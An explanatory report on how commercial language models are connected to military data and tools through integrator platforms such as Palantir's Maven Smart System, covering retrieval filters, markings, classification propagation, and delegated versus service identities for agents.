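# Data access and tool permissions for language models in military software platforms

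## How a language model is connected to military data and software

Armed forces mostly use commercial large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, through a software platform that another company has built around them. The platform feeds the model military data and carries out operations that the model's output calls for, such as looking up a record or filing an order. Data access means the range of records that the platform can feed the model. Tool permissions are the rules that determine which of these operations the platform will carry out. Both are set in the platform, so two headquarters can use the same model with very different data access and tool permissions.

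### One request, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text (many current models also accept images and sound) and produces text. Its training gives it a great deal of general knowledge, but current facts, such as how much diesel a particular depot holds this morning, have to be supplied in the input. The model also cannot open a file, send a message, or otherwise affect the world unless another program reads its output and acts on it.

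Suppose an army officer plans supply convoys, and her headquarters has set up an assistant for the job. The platform behind it keeps four kinds of record: units, supply stocks, routes and threat reports. It also offers two ways to make changes. Drafting a movement order writes a proposed order into the record of the unit that would drive the convoy. Submitting the order makes it official and sends it to that unit.

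Palantir, the American data company whose software underlies the main US military case, uses the term Ontology for an organisation's shared model of its data, logic and actions. A class of thing, such as a route, is an object type, and a defined way of changing such things is an action type. *Why create an Ontology?*, a page in Palantir's public manual, compares the objects to nouns and the actions to verbs. In these terms, the convoy assistant has four object types and two action types.

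Now the planner asks for something, and the following happens:

1. She types her request: find a safe route for tomorrow's fuel convoy to the forward battalion, and prepare the order. The platform wraps her words in a longer text. That text also holds standing instructions and a description of each tool, a tool being a function that the model's output can ask the platform to run.
2. The platform searches the records open to this assistant and adds what it finds, say the battalion's fuel level, three possible routes and last night's threat reports. A data store or feed that can supply the input in this way is a retrieval source.
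3. The model produces text. This may be a plain answer, or it may be a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in the details: draft a movement order, for this transport company, on the northern route, leaving at 04:00. So far nothing has changed anywhere.
4. Ordinary software in the platform reads the tool call and checks it. Is the tool on this assistant's list? Do the details make sense? Do the permissions in force cover this unit and this route? If so, the platform runs the function. Otherwise it returns an error.
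5. The platform adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. The new output may be another tool call, or it may be a reply telling the planner that her draft is ready.

An agent is a program that repeats this loop until the task ends. Fetching data can be one of its tools. The model's output can then specify a record to fetch partway through the task, so the platform does not have to select all the data at the start. Palantir presents this as a better design than plain retrieval, which its manual describes as limited to data.

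In this cycle, the platform decides what goes into the model's input and which tool calls to run. If the platform never retrieves threat reports, the model cannot use last night's reports, however the user rewords the question. If "submit a movement order" is missing from the tool list, the model can still write "I have submitted the order", but the platform will not have submitted one.

All agents use this loop, whoever makes them, but Palantir's manual also describes the checks. According to the manual, the platform works out access policies afresh for every interaction by a person or an agent. A tool call requires, at minimum, access to the objects it touches, and a tool can carry further conditions. In the manual's example, a fictional maker of medical equipment has an agent that by default can only stage a change for a person to review. The customer can later let a trusted agent skip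 that review. Because customers can adjust the checks, the manual does not show how strictly any particular customer has set them.

### The four parties

A request like the convoy planner's involves four parties. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model. The integrator, such as Palantir or Scale AI, connects the model to military data and software. The government customer buys the service and is responsible for the data, and the user types the question.

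These roles are separate because the developer usually does not run the system in which the military uses its model. A hosted model runs inside a platform or cloud that someone else operates. Palantir's *AIP architecture*, another page of the public manual, lists GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models available to customers through infrastructure that Palantir manages. Palantir promises there that outside model providers retain none of the data that passes through and use none of it for retraining. This is the company's description of its own commercial product. If it also holds for military work, the developer would keep no record of the convoy planner's question or the threat reports submitted with it.

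Official descriptions seem to differ on whether the integrator, Palantir, or its government customer owns Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's command and targeting platform. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*, reports a Marine Corps message that describes MSS as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software platform containing data that the Defense Department owns. In a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop (2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), called MSS "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The vendor normally owns such software, and the customer pays to use it. The two descriptions may refer to different layers, with the government owning its data and its installation and Palantir owning the code. Under either description,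 Palantir's staff are close to the system's daily operation, and the Department owns the data.

### Impact Levels

The models a user can reach also depend on the network. The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. IL2 covers public and other low-risk information, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, the official category for unclassified material that is not for release. IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including data in national security systems. IL6 covers classified data up to secret. Top secret systems are outside this scale and follow separate rules.

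A grade applies to a whole system and limits how sensitive its data may be. It does not determine what a particular person or assistant may do within the system. In the convoy example, stock levels might be on an IL5 network and threat reports on an IL6 one. An assistant installed only on the IL5 network could plan around fuel and road distances, but without access to reports of last night's ambush, however capable its model is.

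MSS spans several of these networks. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Marine Corps expansion would bring "unfettered" access to unclassified, secret and top secret capabilities, but the message itself offers accounts only on networks a person is already authorized to use.

### Maven Smart System

MSS came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes a platform meant to solve three problems: drones and satellites collected far more imagery than analysts could watch, sensors produced data in incompatible formats, and finding a target and choosing a weapon for it were done in different software. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven,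 recalled that people had spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Although these figures are his recollection rather than a measurement, they explain why the platform's main purpose is to combine data.

MSS shows users a map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select one, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Little of this needs a language model. The computer vision came first, and language models were added to a system that already let users act on its data.

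In 2024, the MSS deployment at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 distinct sources, according to CSIS, which drew on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. CSIS does not say how many of the 179 sources the language-model tools can retrieve data from, which might be all of them or only a handful.

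The data covers more than targets. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026), an Army article, mentions data ranging from weather to troop locations. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), every US combatant command now uses MSS, and the Department is extending it to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. These uses make a convoy planner an ordinary user of such a system.

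CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 Maven Smart System users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026. That is roughly a fivefold increase in sixteen months, though neither number shows how many people use the platform's language-model tools.

Those tools belong to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the layer that connects language models to the Ontology. CSIS names three of them in MSS, with short descriptions from Palantir documents that the company has not published:

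- Maven Threads lets users carry out various tasks and one-off analyses with documents that they upload themselves.
- Maven Agent Studio gives users interactive assistants "equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools".
- Maven Logic is a development tool, usable without writing code, for building, testing and releasing functions that rely on a language model.

Threads, Agent Studio and Logic are involved at different points in the request cycle. With Threads, the user supplies much of the input by hand. Agent Studio seems the best fit for the convoy assistant, since it connects a model to standing sources and tools. Logic could produce one of the assistant's parts, such as a function that reads a threat report and returns the stretch of road it concerns. These are inferences from one-line descriptions, which omit what permissions an assistant has and who may build one.

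In a 2023 Palantir demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives possible courses of action and starts parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was illustrative, and CSIS notes that it showed planned capabilities. An example closer to practice appears in a March 2026 company blog post, in which detections from another firm's AI system flow into MSS, where users can question an AIP agent about them in plain language. CSIS also describes an administrative use, a disclosure policy library supported by a language model, which helps determine what intelligence the United States can share with allies.

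Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the language models add. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then handled the imagery side of MSS, told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining how anyone measured it.

### The models behind it

For its first years with language models, MSS used Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through AIP, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models there. This use of Claude ended in 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use.

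Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that all the MSS and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that people on Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, so OpenAI and xAI models are in use on MSS. A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list for the whole Department on American television: xAI, OpenAI, Google, and open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that the people building AI applications pick the model (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The interview does not establish that Google's Gemini or Nemotron runs on MSS specifically.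 Neither man said which exact model versions were in use or on which networks.

Sankar also said that the replacement had no operational impact. His company sells the ability to switch models, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the design. If the data connections, tools and checks are all part of the platform, a new model can work with them from its first day.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's other main route to these models, is a department-wide portal for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August 2026. One official with access complained to Vincent that they couldn't build agents on the portal or connect it to an email inbox, and that they got more done at home with a private subscription. The complaint was about missing connections,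 not the model. Other users may be able to build agents, since a photograph with the article shows the portal's task force teaching sailors to do so in July.

### Where the public evidence stops

Palantir publishes long manuals, but they describe its commercial product. The evidence connecting them to MSS comes from CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation stating that "MSS is powered by the Palantir Platform" and identified AIP as the layer through which MSS uses language models. This is good evidence that MSS has the features described in the manuals: object types, action types, policies that the software computes at each interaction, and markings (labels on data that bar anyone not cleared for it). It is much weaker evidence of how MSS is configured, because the same platform can host both an agent that only reads records and one that changes them without human review.

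The commercial and military versions differ in at least one known way. Commercial customers choose among many models in a catalogue, while classified networks, as CSIS points out, severely limit the choice. Other features may also be missing or altered. A manual's description of a control can therefore safely be read only as evidence that Palantir's software can provide it. Showing that a military customer has switched it on requires separate evidence from an official, a contract or a reporter. The manuals support the description of the convoy assistant's parts and how they fit together, but whether anyone on MSS has built a similar assistant, and with which permissions, is not public.

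## What the model may read

A data store on the platform is a retrieval source for the convoy assistant only if someone has connected it to the assistant and current permissions let the assistant read at least some of its records for the request.

People who talk about an AI's "access" to data often run together three different amounts. Held data is everything stored in the platform. Permitted data is the part that the model's queries can reach. Input data is the part that goes into the model's input on one particular request, and it is usually tiny. Permitted data is an overlap of sets:

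permitted = held ∩ connected to the assistant ∩ open to the requesting identity ∩ open to the model

The requesting identity may be the planner's own or the agent's own account, a choice covered in the next section. The last set is included because administrators can bar a model from data that its user may read. The 179 sources that CSIS reported at Central Command are held data. A language model there could have been permitted to query all 179 and still have received only five records from one of them.

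### How records reach the input

Palantir's software can fetch records before the model runs or in response to the model's output. The company calls records fetched beforehand "retrieval context". According to Palantir's *Retrieval context*, the software fetches these records automatically with every new message, and the person who builds the assistant chooses their sources.

If the records come from the Ontology, the builder can supply a fixed set of objects every time or have the platform run a semantic search for the objects most relevant to the message. For semantic search, a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then ranks objects by how close their lists are to the message's. The builder can start from the whole object type or from a filtered set, such as the reports inside the map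 area on the planner's screen. The builder also picks which properties (the fields of each object) the platform prints into the input. By default, it prints every property it can print as text. If the permissions allowed it, a convoy assistant left on that setting would feed in a threat report's remarks and source field along with its date and grid reference.

Documents work in a similar way. The platform can insert their full text, or it can search them and insert only the most relevant passages, though search is still in beta. For more elaborate retrieval, a programmer can write a function, and the platform adds whatever text it returns to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Retrieved text is therefore placed next to the builder's own instructions. The section on least privilege explains why this matters if an enemy wrote some of that text.

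The object query tool lets the model fetch data through its own queries, within limits the builder sets. According to Palantir's *Tools*, the builder lists the object types the tool may reach and can limit which of their properties are available. The model can then filter those objects, count or total them, inspect single ones and follow links between them, for instance from a route to the reports about it. Palantir presents limiting properties as a way to save tokens (the units in which models process text), so a builder who wants to keep a field secret should not rely on that limit alone.

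The two methods suit different questions. If the planner asks how many attacks the northern route has seen since Monday, an object query can filter by route and date and return a count. A semantic search returns the few reports closest in meaning to her question, which don't show how many other reports there are.

Both methods limit how many objects the model receives. Ontology context returns five by default, according to a reply in *AIP Agent Studio*, a thread on Palantir's user forum, and builders can change that number. Palantir's *AIP Logic FAQ* describes a similar limit for object queries in its no-code tool. An agent can also receive fewer objects than the limit allows, without warning. In another thread, *Object Query used by AIP Agent is limited to 6 results*, a user described a query that allowed up to 100 objects and matched about 20, of which the agent received six. The user noticed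 only by opening the full list and counting. Palantir staff could not reproduce the problem, so it may have been a temporary bug.

### The filters underneath

Controls on the data itself determine who has permission to read threat reports. A builder does not grant that permission by adding the reports to the object query tool.

The broadest of these is the project, a container for related resources in Foundry, Palantir's underlying data platform. People hold roles in a project, such as Viewer or Editor. Palantir's *Ontology permissions* describes a newer arrangement, still in beta, in which a Viewer role on an object type reveals only its structure. To see the objects themselves, a person also needs access to the data behind them or has to satisfy a policy on the object type. The planner might thus learn that the platform has a type for informants' reports, with fields for place and reliability,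 but be unable to open any of the reports.

Policies control access to rows and columns. Palantir's *Manage granular policies* describes row policies, which compare a user's attributes with values in the data. A row policy for the convoy planner might release a threat report only if its area field matches her division's area. Because such a policy depends on current values, an ordinary edit can change who sees a record. Palantir's *Configure restricted-view-backed object types* gives the example of a support ticket that one team can no longer see after someone reassigns it to another. Similarly, an analyst who corrects a threat report's area from north to east could unintentionally hide it from the planner's assistant.

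According to Palantir's *Object and property security policies*, a person who fails an object's policy cannot see the object. A person who passes that policy but fails a property's policy sees the object with a null (an empty value) for that property. Unless the builder adds an explanation, a model that receives the null cannot distinguish an informant's name that was withheld from one that nobody recorded.

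Markings apply on top of roles, according to Palantir's *Markings*. Even a dataset's owner cannot open it without access to its marking, and a dataset with several markings requires access to all of them. A marking also passes to everything inside a marked folder and to every dataset that a program computes from marked data. It stays until someone with a specific, centrally managed permission removes it, which is meant for cases where the sensitive part is gone. In Palantir's hospital example, a program deletes patients' identifiers, a reviewer checks the program, and the cleaned dataset gets a less restrictive marking.

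Classified data needs additional controls. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* describes labels in a hierarchy, so that clearance for top secret data can include access to secret data. Labels can also name alternative groups, so a member of either group can open data labelled for release to Britain and Canada. A derived dataset automatically takes the highest classification among its inputs. Foundry leaves these controls off by default, and configuring them requires Palantir's involvement. MSS probably uses them or something close to them, though this is an inference from the fact that it holds classified data.

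Administrators can use markings to limit which data a language model receives. For models that customers connect themselves, a policy for one model completely replaces the general policy, according to Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*. If the general policy admits only a few approved markings but the new model's own policy is "Allow any data", the new model can receive everything. Even with a strict general policy, an administrator would still have to check each model separately.

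Administrators must also enable AIP for every organisation whose marking a project carries before AIP will work on the project's resources, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. If two organisations share a project, either can therefore keep language models from reading its material by leaving AIP off.

### Ten thousand threat reports

Suppose the platform holds 10,000 threat reports when the planner asks for a safe route. The numbers below are invented, except for the five in the last step, which is the default.

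| Stage | Reports left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Held by the platform | 10,000 | |
| After the marking filter | 7,400 | 2,000 have a marking that the planner lacks; 600 have one that administrators keep from the model |
| After the row filter | 1,850 | 5,550 concern other divisions' areas |
| After the search cut-off | 5 | 1,845 ranked lower in the semantic search |

The model receives five reports, which is 0.05 percent of the reports held and about 0.3 percent of those permitted. These may be enough if they are the right ones.

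Suppose that 12 of the 1,850 permitted reports concern the northern route in the past two days. One describes fresh digging beside a culvert, but it gives a grid reference without naming the road, so it ranks seventh, too low to reach the model. The model's output, "none of the recent reports mention explosives on the northern route", would be consistent with its input, but the convoy could still drive over a bomb. A cut-off of ten would have included the report. So would an object query for all reports within a kilometre of the road, if the reports had a location field that the tool could filter on.

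If the culvert report is one of the 2,000 that the planner may not see, no search setting will help. If it is one of the 600, she could open it herself in another window, but the assistant's answer gives her no reason to look. The model cannot warn her because its input does not include a count of what the filters removed.

The table assumes that the platform filters reports by permission before searching them. A system that picked the five nearest reports out of all 10,000 and then discarded the forbidden ones would often return almost nothing. If relevance is unrelated to permission, each of the five has a 1,850 in 10,000 chance of being permitted, so the system would return 0.9 reports on average. Palantir describes its row policies as returning only the rows that a user may see, which suggests that filtering comes first, but *Retrieval context* does not give the order.

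When an assistant fails to answer a question that its documents should cover, Palantir's *Ontology-augmented generation* advises builders to check first whether the relevant material reached the model. It also recommends starting without search if everything fits into the input. At 300 words each, the 1,850 permitted reports total 555,000 words, which would be slow and expensive to send with every message. The 12 about the northern route total only 3,600 words, which fits easily into the model's input. For this planner, filtering the reports precisely and giving the model all that remain would be safer than running a sophisticated search over all 1,850.

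### Following data after it has been read

The filters described so far control what a model can read. A model also rewrites what it reads, and the rewritten text may go to people who are not permitted to read the original.

Palantir's mandatory controls (markings, classifications and organisation boundaries) pass from source data to derived data. Its row and column policies apply only when the source data is read. Palantir's *Access control propagation* lists the points where these policies stop applying, including tool calls in AIP Logic. Once a tool has returned Ontology data to the model, the data can appear in any of the model's outputs with "no remaining association to the source policy". So although the planner's row policy keeps other divisions' reports from her, it doesn't stop her assistant from putting her own division's reports into a message to someone else.

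Provenance-based checks are meant to close this gap by testing the recipient of a piece of data against the restrictions on every source that contributed to it. For example, one function might read reports with an informant marking, a second might turn them into a danger score for each kilometre of road, and a third might send the scores to a contractor. A check on the third function alone would find only a harmless-looking list of numbers. With provenance, each output takes all the restrictions of its inputs, so the scores keep the informant marking and the platform finds it when the third function tries to send them.

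According to Palantir's *Security Overview*, the platform's provenance and lineage features keep mandatory controls attached to each unit of data. This is quite precise for stored datasets, because the platform records which version of each input went into each output. It is less precise in Code Workspaces, an environment for programmers. According to Palantir's *Interact with external systems*, a connection from a workspace to an outside system can have a list of the markings allowed on data sent through it. If a workspace has such a connection, the platform blocks access to any dataset with a marking that isn't on the list, even if the program would not have sent that data anywhere.

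Checks also affect single functions. The forum post *Python Function fails with Source* describes a function for sending WhatsApp messages that the platform stopped before it contacted the outside service. The error code referred to a missing setting for exports without markings validation, so the platform appears to refuse by default, at least for that kind of connection.

A language model complicates such a chain because any word it produces might depend on any part of its input, whereas in an ordinary program one can trace which inputs affect which outputs. The cautious rule is to give the output every marking in the conversation, but markings then accumulate quickly. If one permitted report in ten has the informant marking, and each of ten messages brings in five new reports at random, the chance of at least one marked report in the conversation is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent.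 Even a reply that reads "leave at 04:00" would then be hidden from the drivers because it had the marking.

Palantir advises customers to use a mandatory control when protection must extend to model outputs, which implies that markings carry over to those outputs. The same page does not explain how a marking attaches to a sentence a model has just written, or whether the platform applies the cautious rule or a finer one. A feature for classified documents suggests that the problem is not fully solved. Palantir's *Envelope security [Beta]* lets a user set a document's classification in advance, after which the document can load only data within that limit, even if the user could read more. Editing with AIP does not work in these documents because "marked content cannot be passed to arbitrary functions". Palantir gives up the language model there to keep the document's label accurate.

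Logs of an agent's work need protection too, since they may contain the reports it retrieved. Palantir says data markings also control who can read those logs.

### Facts that become sensitive together

Several facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the filters all allow the planner to read that the forward battalion has ordered three times its usual fuel for Thursday, that a bridging company is moving up the same road, and that engineers have been measuring the river. Her assistant combines these facts and tells her that the battalion is preparing to cross the river on Friday, which reveals a planned attack.

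Palantir's inheritance rule requires a summary's label to be at least as high as the highest label among its sources, so it would allow a summary of three unclassified sources to be labeled unclassified even if the summary should be secret. The Impact Level doesn't help either, because the summary would already be on a network approved only for unclassified data.

A good analyst could infer an attack from data on fuel, units and routes, but language models make this easier. An assistant that can query all three may present the facts together a hundred times a day to users who are not looking for an attack.

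An administrator has a few partial remedies. One is to save all summaries in a project that has a higher classification, so that only people cleared for that project can open them. Another is to keep the facts apart with Palantir's scoped sessions, in which a user picks a subset of markings at login and works with only those until switching. This would separate fuel data from bridging data only if each had its own marking, and it would prevent the planner from doing the part of her job that requires both.

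A finer approach sets separate permissions for seeing data and for using it in a calculation. Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness argue in *ARGOS* (2025) that older access controls assume a fixed list of operations, but a language model can write a new database query for every question. Their design checks the parts of each query instead. A policy might let a query use department numbers to choose which employees' salaries to add up, but not let it display the department numbers. For the convoy, a query could use threat positions to rule out roads without placing those positions in the model's input.

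The answer would still reveal something, because if the northern route disappears from the list, the planner can guess why. The rule that Pathirage and colleagues formalise also checks a reference within a single query against the policies on the data it refers to. Three permitted queries, one each for fuel, bridging and the river, would pass it just as they pass Palantir's filters. To catch the combination, someone has to decide beforehand which facts are dangerous together, and neither *ARGOS* nor Palantir's manual offers a method for doing so.

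### A search index of mixed classifications

A semantic search needs an index, which is a stored collection of passages and their embeddings. If a program builds one index from unclassified, secret and top secret reports, what classification should the index have?

If it were treated as a single dataset, it would inherit every marking. Only people who hold all of those markings could search it, and the planner would lose access even to the unclassified reports. Palantir's *Markings on Iceberg tables* describes the same effect in Iceberg, an open format for large tables. A reader generally has to satisfy the markings on every stored version of the table, and a marking added on one branch can lock people out of the others.

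Deleting the offending report may not help either. According to Palantir's *Manage markings*, if a dataset grows by additions, the sources of its latest version still include the old inputs. An index of daily threat reports would probably grow this way, so a single top secret report indexed by mistake in March could still keep the planner out in June.

The alternative is to label each passage. Palantir's *Restricted views* describes a table with a column of markings. One row might require markings A1 and A2, and the next only B1. Readers see only the rows whose markings they hold. An index could work the same way if a program split every report into passages, stored each passage as an object and copied the report's markings onto it. A passage that included parts of both a secret and an unclassified paragraph would need the stricter label.

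Protection then depends on that column. In Palantir's example of airline passengers, some of them VIPs, the builder switches off the inherited markings for the whole object type, because otherwise ordinary staff could see no passengers at all, and relies on the row policy instead. If the program that fills in the column skips a label, the inherited marking is no longer there to catch the mistake. When someone saves the objects as an ordinary dataset, the platform applies the strictest combination of markings. Palantir's page does not describe an equivalent safeguard for passages that go into a model's input, and the row policy applies only when the data is read.

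Labeling each passage separately is still the better design for the convoy planner, since a single label for the whole index would leave her assistant with nothing to search. An administrator would want to test the index by signing in as users with different clearances and searching for passages each user should not be able to find. Palantir has a tool for testing a policy on a chosen user and object, but testing individual objects would not cover how search results are ranked.

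### Intelligence that its originator controls

Some intelligence comes with a condition that the recipient may not pass it on without permission from the agency that produced it. The US marking for this is ORCON, short for originator control. Suppose an allied service supplies the culvert report on that condition. The planner may read it, but she may not share it with the drivers who will receive her movement order, some of whom work for a contractor.

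The closest arrangement to originator control in Palantir's manual is one marking per data owner. Palantir's *Markings* describes a hypothetical bank where each department decides who gets its marking. A report made from a department's data carries that department's marking, and anyone without the marking must get it from the department before reading the report. This reproduces much of originator control, because the owner keeps a say in who reads products derived from its data, even those it has never seen.

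It falls short in one respect, because it gives a person permission for a whole category of data, whereas an originator often wants to approve one report for one purpose. A customer could get closer by using a separate marking for each case, as in Palantir's example of a financial investigation. But marking individual reports this way would require thousands of markings, and somebody would have to answer requests for each. Release labels by country do not solve this, because they record an earlier decision about a group and do not send new requests back to the originator.

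Platform administrators typically manage markings, and removing a marking requires a permission on that marking. If the allied service has no account on the American platform, it has to rely on American administrators to respect its wishes. Neither the page on markings nor the one on classification describes a step at which an outside originator approves or refuses a particular release.

The disclosure policy library in MSS is part of a larger feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes this feature as a portal that also processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. CSIS does not report whether the portal handles conditions that allies place on intelligence they share with the United States, or who confirms that a product is releasable before the software sends it.

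Even when the marking is perfect, an order that tells the drivers to leave the road at kilometre 31 reveals what the culvert report was about. The drivers cannot read the order if it inherits the marking, but a person who removes the marking so that they can is making the release decision that belonged to the ally. The planner might avoid this with an order that follows the southern route and gives no reason. To write it, the planner would need to know which parts of the assistant's draft came from the restricted report.

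### What narrow and wide access cost

The harm from narrow access is hard to measure, because nobody sees the report that was missing from an answer. Restrictive data rules have also been a problem for the Pentagon's wider plan to link sensors and commanders across the services, according to CSIS, which cites an April 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. That finding concerns data sharing in general. Such rules may do more harm when a language model is used, because it can produce a fluent and confident answer from whatever it receives, while a human analyst facing a nearly empty screen might start asking questions.

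Giving a model wide access to data increases the risk of disclosure, and the damage can be permanent. If an informant's report reaches the wrong reader, the informant may be killed, and the agency that lost the informant may stop sharing intelligence.

The balance between showing the model too much and too little differs from filter to filter. The planner is already entitled to read everything the search cut-off hides, so the cut-off protects no secrets from her. Raising it from 5 to 50 would add about 13,500 words to each request and might well have caught the culvert report. The main reasons to keep it low are expense, slower answers and the risk of more material slipping into a message for someone else. The row filter should stay if it protects an operation in a neighbouring area, but if it exists because her division has no use for other areas' reports, a convoy that crosses a boundary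 is a good reason to relax it.

The markings are the hard part, because relaxing them means showing people things that somebody decided they should not see. Palantir's property policies allow a compromise. An administrator could let the planner's assistant see the date and stretch of road for each of the 2,000 hidden reports, but leave the contents null. The builder would add an instruction explaining what the nulls mean. The assistant could then tell the planner that one report from last night concerns kilometre 31, that its contents are restricted, and that she should call the intelligence staff before sending anyone.

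That pointer also reveals that a report exists. If only one informant lives near kilometre 31, this alone could identify him, and Palantir recommends markings for data whose existence has to stay hidden. For most road reports, this risk is probably small compared with the risk to the convoy. The exceptions would need to stay fully hidden, and the agency that runs the informant is better able to identify them than the person who builds the assistant.

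## Whose permissions the model uses

Row policies and markings restrict access to data based on the requester's identity, such as that of a planner in the right division. A language model has no identity of its own to check. Governments grant security clearances to people, and Palantir notes that a user's access to classification markings may correlate with clearance decisions made outside its platform, but no such process covers GPT or Gemini. When the model's output includes a request for a threat report, the platform therefore has to supply an identity for that request.

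A token, a piece of data that accompanies the request, identifies whose permissions the platform should apply. The same model can receive different reports for the same question if the tokens differ. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns business customers that a valid token may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

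### Delegated and service identity

Under a delegated identity, an agent acts with the permissions of the person using it. When a convoy planner signs in, for example, the platform checks the agent's queries against her permissions. Under a service identity, the agent has its own account. An administrator sets that account's permissions, which stay the same no matter who is using the agent.

Palantir lets an agent act with either a user's permissions or its own through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. According to Palantir's *Authentication and authorization*, each user of an interactive agent should sign in and consent, which produces a token limited to that user's permissions. A background program should instead identify itself with a stored secret and act as a "service user", Palantir's name for the agent's own account.

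Delegation also differs from impersonation, in which the agent would use the planner's login. The records would then show only her name, and an investigator could not tell whether she or the software had opened a report. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that may act on it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action against both the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited.

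### Palantir's rules for combining permissions

For applications that connect through OAuth, including those that serve AI agents, Palantir's *Application restrictions* gives an exact rule:

token scope = permissions of the user or service user ∩ restrictions on the application ∩ operations requested

Operations are kinds of request, such as reading datasets. They do not select particular data, so the user's permissions and the application's project list determine which records are within reach. A user who may read a dataset still cannot read it through a restricted application until someone adds both the dataset's project and the reading operation to the application's lists. New applications are restricted by default. Making one unrestricted removes the project limit, and Palantir advises doing so only with trusted code.

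Other parts of the platform follow different rules. A function built in AIP Logic, the no-code tool, normally runs with the permissions of the person running it, but its builder can switch it to the permissions of the project that contains it, according to Palantir's *Execution mode settings*. Functions written in code load objects with the end user's permissions, according to Palantir's *Permissions* page for functions. Automate, which runs tasks when a condition is met, uses the permissions of the automation's owner, according to the *Permissions* page for that tool.

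Palantir's manual gives no single rule for how the user's permissions, the agent's scope and the owner's permissions combine in every case, so an administrator has to find out which component runs each step. *Agentic Workflows in Foundry*, Palantir's answers to customers after a webinar, advises them to "verify the runtime", because some agent templates rely on a project's permissions and others may still use an application or a service user. The rules in force on MSS are not public.

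### The convoy planner's records

The choice of rule can be worked out for the convoy assistant with five groups of records:

- A: the drivers' personnel files
- B: units, supply stocks and routes
- C: threat reports from the planner's own area
- D: threat reports from the neighbouring division's area
- E: reports that identify informants

The planner may read A, B and C. The agent's scope is B, C and D because its builder expected convoys to cross the boundary between divisions. The major who owns the agent may read all five.

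| Rule | What the agent can read | What the planner could not have read herself |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the planner's permissions and the agent's scope | B, C | Nothing |
| Service identity alone | B, C, D | D |
| Owner's rights | A, B, C, D, E | D, E |

The intersection also removes the agent's access to the personnel files, which the planner may read but the agent does not need. With delegated identity and no restrictions on the application, the agent could read A, B and C.

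Adding the major to the intersection would change nothing here, because he is allowed to read everything. But if he later lost access to C, the planner would also lose the threat reports under a three-way intersection. Palantir's formula for applications avoids this problem because it does not include the owner.

Under the service identity, D can enter the model's input. Row policies stop applying once the data has been read, so whether the planner then sees D depends on the builder's instructions and how reliably the model follows them. When a Palantir Logic function runs with its project's permissions, the user must still have access to the markings on the resources it uses. This check would protect D if the neighbouring division's reports had a marking that the planner lacked, but not if only a row policy separated D from C.

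### The confused deputy

A program with wide permissions can end up using them for someone whose permissions are narrow. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident behind the name, which dates from his time at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there, found it valid, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

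Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the customer. The compiler had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, since the directory contained other sensitive files and more might be added.

The convoy planner could accidentally cause a similar failure. She asks for a summary of threats along the whole eastern road, part of which runs through the neighbouring division's area. If the agent uses a service identity, its query for D succeeds because its account may read D, and the neighbouring division's reports appear in her summary.

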